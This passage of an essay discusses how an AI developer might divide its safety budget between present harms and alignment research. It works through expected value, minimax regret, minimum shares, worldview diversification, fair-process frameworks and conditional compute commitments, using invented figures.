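Openness also carries legal risk. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks could be used against it in litigation. A company that investigates a danger and publishes the results may give future plaintiffs their best evidence, while a company that never investigated has less to disclose. This makes research into a product's own harms less likely to be funded anyway, and so a better use of discretionary money.

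### Who else pays?

Governments and charities pay for some alignment research, though the sums are modest. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched an international fund called the Alignment Project with £15 million, about the cost of one step in the running example. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for around $40 million of technical safety research.

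Work on present harms has other funders. In October 2025, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an initiative that supports work on subjects such as democracy, education and jobs. Banks also spend heavily on detecting fraud. Since 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse victims of many bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim, so they have a financial reason to stop a scam whether or not the criminal used AI.

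A rival developer might also pay for the same work. Suppose the alignment research in the table would prevent its 640 expected DALYs evenly over ten years, but a competitor would publish the same finding a year later. Doing the work first would then prevent only 64 more DALYs than waiting, at more than $300,000 each. If most of the danger fell in that first year instead, the head start could prevent nearly all 640. The calculation assumes that the competitor would publish, but it might keep the finding private if it also helped it build better models.

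### Work that only the developer can do

It seems to follow that a developer should give its discretionary money to whatever nobody else funds. The main objection is that the developer can do things that nobody else can, however much money they have, because it has the unreleased models, records of how they behave inside the company, and millions of conversations with users. Ziosi notes that frontier companies also hold much of the relevant technical expertise.

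Suppose a developer could fund either a mathematical study of how AI agents form goals or a test of a new alignment method on its strongest unreleased model. Customers won't pay for either, but a university could do the mathematics with a grant. Only the developer can run the test, so it should usually fund that, unless the mathematics is much more promising.

The same reasoning supports some work on present harms. Only the developer can compare how users fared after different responses to a conversation about suicide, and customers are unlikely to insist on such a study. The developer is also the only one who can build a fraud filter into its product, but it has commercial reasons to do so, and special access doesn't make the filter a good use of discretionary money.

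A developer can sometimes support safety work by providing access instead of money. It could let outside researchers, funded by a charity or government, study an unreleased model under supervision. This would take some staff time and give up some secrecy, but might use little of the safety budget. Where this is possible, the developer has less reason to fund the work itself.

### Do warning signs pay for more safety?

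Safety work can also change how much others spend later. One argument is that each company spends roughly as much on safety as its commercial interests justify, so if a charity pays for something the company would soon have needed, such as a better monitor for coding agents, the company spends less and ends up about as safe as before.

The next step in the argument is that visible accidents short of a catastrophe serve as warning signs. They make companies, governments and the public more worried, which leads to more spending and stricter laws. Work that prevents small accidents therefore removes some of the pressure for more safety, and may achieve less in the long run than it seems to. On this view, outside funders should prefer work that companies have little commercial reason to do and that doesn't hide warning signs, such as ambitious alignment research, policy advocacy or methods for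 verifying a treaty.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI added expensive monitoring, paused some training and asked for a stricter law, which fits part of this account. But one incident can't show that spending always returns to the level that commercial interests justify, or that governments respond to accidents with good laws. The 1976 swine flu programme was also a response to a frightening warning.

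The argument is much less suitable as advice to a developer. If a charity declines to fund a monitor, the company can still buy one. But a company that neglects its own monitor to frighten governments knowingly exposes people to harm, when it could warn governments by publishing its near misses instead. Beyond some level of capability, a failure might also be too large to recover from, so waiting for one as a warning could be disastrous.

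### When is a safety budget really fixed?

Dividing a budget makes most sense if spending more on one thing means spending less on another. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines when this assumption is realistic for a developer. It uses "budget" to mean the total usefulness that a developer will give up for safety, which can include delaying a model or not releasing it, as well as spending money.

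The idea works well for a developer that takes the danger seriously but is in a hurry, for example because it thinks a competitor a year behind would be worse. Such a developer can give up only so much, and wants as much safety as possible in return. The idea can also work where managers care less about the danger than some of their staff do. If valuable researchers threaten to resign, the company might agree to safety measures up to a certain total cost and let the researchers choose them. The researchers would choose the ones that reduce the danger most for that cost.

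This picture is wrong when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, because the company then pays for whatever satisfies them. Suppose a regulator wants a $15 million assessment that the safety team considers nearly useless. Refusing to do it wouldn't free $15 million for alignment research, because executives agreed to spend the money only to satisfy the regulator. Redwood Research suggests judging such work case by case, considering both how much safety it would bring and what people can realistically get the company to do. Measures that outsiders can check have an advantage because they are harder for an indifferent company to do badly.

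Customers, courts and legal requirements therefore determine part of a developer's safety budget, and managers decide the rest. Suppose a $100 million budget contains $60 million for safeguards that customers and courts demand, $15 million for legally required catastrophe assessments and $25 million of discretionary money, which all goes to alignment research. Present harms receive 60 per cent of the total but none of the discretionary money. A lawsuit that forced the company to spend $10 million more on safeguards would cut alignment funding by 40 per cent if executives held the total at $100 million, but would not cut it if they paid the extra from revenue.

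The richest developers don't have to keep the total fixed. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than a thousand times the $100 million that all five projects in the running example would cost. Anthropic also has enormous compute bills, but it could still afford another $10 million. Chips and experienced staff are harder to add at short notice, so a real conflict between work on present harms and alignment research is more likely when both need the same engineers this month.

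## How can a lab decide when people disagree about values and odds?

Two managers may agree on every figure in a budget proposal and still want to divide the money differently, because one thinks the company's first duty is to users whom its own products endanger and the other cares most about preventing a disaster that could kill millions. Other colleagues share one another's values but disagree about whether alignment research works. They can't settle these disputes before the next budget is due, so the developer needs a way to decide without full agreement.

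Suppose the developer in the running example has $40 million to divide, in steps of $20 million, between the self-harm safeguard and alignment research. Staff disagree about whether the first $20 million of research would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The second $20 million would lower it by half as much as the first.

| Split of $40m (all figures invented) | DALYs prevented if the effect is 1 in 100,000 | DALYs prevented if the effect is 1 in a million | Largest regret |
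|---|---|---|---|
| All on research | 6,000 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Half on each | 5,600 | 2,000 | 400 |
| All on the safeguard | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

A split's regret is the number of DALYs by which it falls short of the best split. The last column gives the larger of each split's two possible regrets.

Spending everything on the safeguard is never better than the even split. The two do equally well if research has the smaller effect, and the even split prevents 3,600 more DALYs if research has the larger one. The remaining disagreement is whether to spend a second $20 million on research instead of on the first step of the safeguard.

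### Maximize expected value

If p is the probability that research has the larger effect, spending everything on research prevents 600 + 5,400p expected DALYs, and the even split prevents 2,000 + 3,600p. Research prevents more only if p is above 1,400 ÷ 1,800, or about 78 per cent. A sceptic who puts p at 10 per cent and an optimist who puts it at 70 per cent should therefore both choose the even split, and they don't need to agree on p to do so.

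The best argument for this rule is that it accounts for how likely each possibility is, and that a developer that follows it over hundreds of decisions can expect to prevent the most harm in total. *Worldview Diversification*, a statement by Coefficient Giving (the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), adds that donors can take bigger risks than investors because philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. That reasoning is weaker for human extinction, because there would be no later decisions to make up for a bad one.

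The main objection is that nobody can measure p, and that the threshold it has to pass depends on other guesses. If the second $20 million of research did as much as the first, the threshold would fall from 78 to 33 per cent, and the sceptic and the optimist would disagree after all.

Differences in values can matter even more, and further evidence about research can't always settle them. Someone who counts a DALY caused by the company's own products as more than 1.25 times as bad as one caused by a catastrophe should never put everything into research, however confident they are that it works. Someone who weights a catastrophe at more than eight times its DALYs, perhaps because of its effect on future generations, should always do so.

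### Minimize the largest regret

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that requires no probabilities. The decision-maker works out each option's maximum regret, which is the furthest it could fall short of the best choice, then picks the option with the smallest. In the example, that is the even split, with a maximum regret of 400 DALYs.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, explains the appeal of splitting with an imaginary disease called x-pox, which kills everyone who doesn't receive the right treatment. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save the whole population or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, it will certainly save half. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy,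 but splitting avoids the worst error.

The economist has also worked out how large each share should be. In Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the share for option B is

M(B) ÷ [M(A) + M(B)],

where M(B) is the most by which B could turn out better than A, and M(A) is the most by which A could turn out better than B. For the disputed $20 million, more research could be better than the safeguard by 400 DALYs or worse by 1,400. Research should therefore get 400 ÷ 1,800 of it, or about $4.4 million, on top of the first $20 million. The largest regret would then fall from 400 to about 311 DALYs. This works only if part of a step prevents a proportionate part of the harm, which may not be true of a half-finished classifier.

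The strongest argument for the rule is that if a split's largest possible regret is small, the split will do nearly as well as the best one, whatever the truth turns out to be. People who disagree about the odds can also use the rule, since they need to agree only on the range of possible effects.

But agreeing on the range may be just as hard. If the larger effect were above 1.5 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, spending everything on research would have the smallest maximum regret. An enthusiast for research could therefore win the argument by persuading colleagues that a slightly higher figure is possible, without showing that it is likely.

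An option that nobody chooses can also change the result, as the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose somebody proposes a $40 million gamble that would prevent 7,500 DALYs if the optimists are right about research and none if they are wrong. The developer rejects the gamble because its largest regret is 2,000 DALYs. But comparing the other options with the gamble's possible success raises the largest regret of the even split to 1,900 and that of spending everything on research to only 1,500. To minimize its largest regret, the developer should now spend everything on research, although it has learned nothing about research or the safeguard.

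The comparison with x-pox is also imperfect, because splitting a safety budget, unlike splitting the treatments, can't guarantee that half the population survives. Manski gives a similar warning about climate policy, because emissions anywhere affect the whole planet. The table avoids the problem by using expected DALYs. If the developer used actual outcomes instead, the worst case would be a catastrophe that the second $20 million of research would have prevented, with a regret of almost 400 million DALYs. The rule would then give everything to research, however unlikely that case was.

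### Guarantee each aim a minimum share

A developer could promise each aim a minimum share, such as 25 per cent, and divide the rest by expected value. Suppose its managers are 90 per cent confident that research has the larger effect. Without a minimum, they would spend all $40 million on research and prevent 5,460 expected DALYs. With one, they would spend $30 million on research and $10 million on the safeguard, and prevent 5,350, assuming again that half a step of spending prevents half as much harm. The minimum lowers the expected benefit by about 2 per cent, but if the managers are wrong about research, it more than doubles the harm prevented, from 600 DALYs to 1,300.

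A guarantee also protects each aim from sudden pressure, and neither side has to convince the other first.

A mathematical argument also favors equal shares. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarizes work by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, who found that an even division comes close to maximizing the worst-case expected result when knowledge of every option is similarly poor. That condition doesn't hold here, because a developer can observe how people use its safeguard but can't observe how research changes the probability of catastrophe. The argument about protection from pressure is more relevant to a safety budget.

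The main objection is that any minimum is arbitrary and may protect poor spending, as England's Cancer Drugs Fund did. Minimum shares can also leave little room for anything else. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that others can inspect, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. The plan does this deliberately to slow capability research, but a safety team that guaranteed 95 per cent of its budget would struggle to respond to a new danger.

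### Divide the money among moral outlooks

Coefficient Giving divides money among four "worldviews", which combine moral values with beliefs about how to do good. One gives priority to measurable improvements in people's health and income, another to preventing global catastrophes, and the other two concern scientific progress and animals. Each one's share generally depends on how credible the organization finds it. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, the organization explained that the shares don't have to be equal.

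The best argument for this approach is that people may have no common scale for comparing their values. Coefficient Giving points out that someone who gives animal suffering even a little weight may rank work against factory farming far above global health, while someone who gives it none will see no value in the work on factory farming, and no experiment could show which of them is right. The organization admits that its approach does not maximize impact by any single standard, and that the idea of incomparable values is controversial.

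If a developer's leaders give 60 per cent credibility to an outlook that puts present harms first and 40 per cent to one that puts catastrophes first, the safeguard would receive $24 million and research $16 million. The table compares this split with the results of the other rules, assuming that partly funding a step achieves a proportionate share of its effect.

| Rule and assumption (figures invented) | Research | Safeguard | DALYs prevented, larger effect | DALYs prevented, smaller effect |
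|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 50% confident in the larger effect | $20m | $20m | 5,600 | 2,000 |
| Expected value, 90% confident | $40m | $0 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Smallest maximum regret, whole steps only | $20m | $20m | 5,600 | 2,000 |
| 25% minimum for each, 90% confident | $30m | $10m | 5,800 | 1,300 |
| Outlooks weighted 60% and 40% | $16m | $24m | 4,880 | 2,000 |

The 60–40 split never prevents more DALYs than the even split. A lab that favours present harms spends its last $4 million on the weak second step of the safeguard, which prevents 80 DALYs, when the same money might have prevented 800 through research.

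The main objection to separate budgets is that they can leave everyone worse off than necessary. Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that moving money between budgets could improve the result by every outlook's standards, although finding such moves would take a lot of work. Suppose a company divides 120 new posts and 120 units of compute equally between two teams. A safeguards project needs three posts and one unit of compute, while an alignment project needs one post and three units. Each team can run 20 projects. If the safeguards team trades 30 units of compute for 30 of the alignment team's posts, each can run 30.

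Letting the outlooks trade would fix this, and Open Philanthropy considered treating them as separate agents that could make agreements. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a similar "moral parliament", in which each outlook has delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain and vote. Sempere regards trading as a hack that leaves deeper problems unsolved. In practice, somebody also has to guess what the delegates would agree to, because they are imaginary.

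*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* justifies proportional shares mathematically by showing that proportional shares minimize the average squared difference between the chosen split and the one the correct outlook would choose. But a developer wants to prevent harm, and a split close to the ideal one can still prevent much less harm.

This approach suits disagreements about values better than those about facts. Whether an alignment method works is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer, and a developer that treated "yes" and "no" as rival outlooks would have less reason to investigate. A developer could use expected value to handle disagreements about odds and guarantee minimum shares of the budget to outlooks it can't compare, but somebody would still have to choose the shares.

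### What makes a decision fair?

Health planners faced the same problem when they could not agree on principles precise enough to determine who should get treatment. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin suggested that people might more easily agree on a fair process. They introduced their framework, called accountability for reasonableness, in a 1997 article about American health insurers, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*.

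The aim is a legitimate decision, which may not be the right one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this with a trial. Someone can accept a not-guilty verdict because the trial was fair and still believe the defendant did it. An AI developer could meet the framework's four conditions in the following ways.

| Condition | What it requires | What an AI developer could do |
|---|---|---|
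| Relevance | Decision-makers rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant | Judge every project by harm prevented, uncertainty, duties to victims and who else would pay |
| Publicity | Anyone can see the decision and the reasons for it | Publish the split, the main estimates and the arguments against it |
| Appeals | People can challenge the decision and offer new evidence | Give a written answer within 30 days, from people who did not make the decision |
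| Enforcement | Somebody ensures that the other three conditions hold | Give a board committee the power to block a budget that skipped a step |

The heads of the safeguards and alignment teams know the most about the projects, but both want the money. They could present proposals and answer questions but not vote. The voting members could include a finance manager, a clinician who treats suicidal patients, a bank's fraud investigator and an outside researcher who studies loss of control. At least one member should represent people who never use the company's products, since customers already have some influence.

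The company could publish how much money, staff time and compute went to each aim, the range of estimates behind the decision, and why it rejected the best of the other proposals. It would have to withhold details that could help criminals evade a safeguard. An outside audit, like those proposed for verifying an AI slowdown, could check the published compute figures.

The framework doesn't require public participation, which Daniels considers neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy because nobody elected the participants or can recall them (Hutton Ferris and Kniess, 2026, *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*). Participants may still contribute reasons that experts would miss, but in Oregon's consultation on its Medicaid programme, citizens ranked vasectomies above hip replacements. A panel of 10 to 25 randomly chosen citizens that meets over several weekends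 costs between £30,000 and £100,000, a small fraction of a $40 million budget. The greater risk is that people will consider the exercise manipulative if the developer invites them only for publicity.

A company's executives decide how much risk to impose on people who never agreed to it, and a fair process doesn't give the company the authority to do that. Publishing good reasons for dividing $40 million also doesn't show that the total was enough.

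### Do fair processes change decisions?

The protocol for an English study, *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, notes that Daniels and Sabin's claims are normative, meaning they are about how decisions ought to be made. Researchers can still test whether a different process leads to different decisions.

Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues ran a randomized trial in six Canadian communities that had to choose from a list of 37 priorities for treating chronic disease (*Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*, 2014). In three communities, health professionals received the results of a patient survey and then deliberated with patients for two days. In the other three, professionals deliberated among themselves.

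Including patients shifted the groups' priorities towards access to care and helping patients manage their own illness. Professionals alone concentrated on the technical quality of treatment for single diseases. The correlation between patients' and professionals' priorities rose from 0.27 to 0.69 in the communities where patients took part, compared with a change from 0.18 to 0.19 in the others. Both patients and professionals had changed their minds. Involving patients raised the cost of the process by 17 per cent.

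The study had only three communities in each group, so its result could depend heavily on local circumstances. A later review, *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, called it the most rigorous study found but noted that the study couldn't assess whether local officials would carry out the recommendations.

*The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems* (Byskov, Marchal and colleagues, 2014) describes an attempt to use all four conditions in one district each of Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia. In the Tanzanian district, officials visited 12 villages and added needs they heard about to a later health plan. They also posted their priorities on public notice boards. But only about one in ten of the health facilities that displayed the priorities received any appeals, and none of the three districts regularly published the reasons for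 its decisions. In the Kenyan district, the process barely took hold, largely because senior staff kept changing. The study had no comparison districts, so it is hard to know how much the framework itself achieved.

Experts in a Canadian programme to reduce waiting times did not explain their reasons clearly, and the public had no part in their decisions, according to *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*. A developer should therefore expect explaining how it splits its safety budget to be harder than publishing the percentages, and should write down its reasons before announcing the split.

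The Canadian trial is encouraging, but it also suggests a danger for a safety budget. If the people who attend influence the priorities, inviting victims of today's products will probably move money towards present harms. Victims of a future catastrophe can't attend, so the developer could ask one member to argue for them, though that member may be less persuasive than a parent whose child has died.

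Committees also tend to keep existing policies when they can't agree. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski warns that this habit can prevent people from learning whether an alternative is better. A committee that needs unanimity to change the budget split would probably keep last year's, even if no member could justify it.

### Let the shares change with the evidence

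Manski proposes starting with a split and revising it as results arrive. In one of his examples, a school district knows that its students complete 2.7 years of high school on average. A new summer programme could produce any average from 0 to 4 years. To minimize the largest possible regret, the district gives the programme to (4 − 2.7) ÷ 4, or 32.5 per cent, of its students. After a year, 90 per cent of those students have completed their first year of high school, so the programme's average must be between 0.9 and 3.9 years, and the district raises the share of students in the programme to 40 per cent. After further good results, it raises the share to 50, 70 and finally 100 per cent.

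An AI developer has to act before it can count catastrophes, so it needs indirect evidence, such as a test of whether an alignment method finds faults planted in a model. Suppose the developer starts 50 per cent confident that research has the larger effect, and a study that is right 80 per cent of the time supports that view. Its confidence rises to 80 per cent, just above the 78 per cent needed to justify spending the whole $40 million on research. But moving the money would prevent only 40 more expected DALYs than the even split. If a second, independent study agreed, confidence would rise to 94 per cent and the expected gain to about 294 DALYs. The developer might therefore decide in advance to move the money only after two such results.

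It can help people who disagree about the odds to agree beforehand on what evidence would call for action. *AI companies commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that companies commit to taking safety measures if certain warning signs appear. Someone who thinks a warning sign will never appear should expect the commitment to require little, while someone who expects it soon gets a promise of action. Many developers already have such policies for security and other protections. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes them as conditional red lines for AI capabilities.

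*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, proposes something similar for safety compute. Developers would devote 25 per cent of compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the share would rise further as models improved. The index combines results from many benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on it.

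The 25 per cent comes from nuclear power plants, where ptd estimates that safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs. The 205 comes from comparing the roughly $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster with the roughly $3 billion to $6 billion cost of a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. If the danger doubles with every five points, it takes about seven doublings, or 35 points, to get from the hack's cost to Chernobyl's. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified, and neither number is a good estimate of what AI safety needs. A power plant's construction costs are weak evidence about the benefit of spending more on alignment research, and nobody has shown that five points double the danger. The proposal is more useful for setting a share and a measurable condition in advance.

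### Fixed or conditional shares?

Companies could game either a fixed or a conditional share by relabelling other work as safety. A company that monitored all its work at the 20 per cent overhead that Constantin reported for OpenAI would use a sixth of its compute for monitoring. If monitoring counted as safety work, the company would be two-thirds of the way to a 25 per cent target before doing any safety research. With a conditional share, a company could also avoid meeting the condition by delaying a test or choosing an easier one, though outside testing on fixed dates would make that harder.

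Delay is a problem only for conditional shares. A company might need nine months to hire and train researchers, and in that time METR's time horizons would grow almost sixfold at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. By ptd's conversion, that is about 12 points on the index, so a company that wanted its researchers ready at 205 would have to start hiring at about 193. A fixed share avoids the wait, and Gan found that committing to one early loses little in most of the cases tested, unless safety research also speeds up capabilities.

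Fixed shares are also more stable. A jump from 6 to 25 per cent after one test could force a company to fund weak projects in a hurry. A gradual increase would help. If the share rose by half a percentage point for each index point above 169, it would go from 6 per cent at 169 to 24 per cent at 205, and a two-point measurement error would change it by only one percentage point.

A developer could combine the two by guaranteeing each aim a fixed minimum and dividing the rest according to evidence. It would also need to decide what happens if nobody produces the evidence. If the safety share rises automatically whenever a scheduled test is late, executives have a reason to run the test on time.
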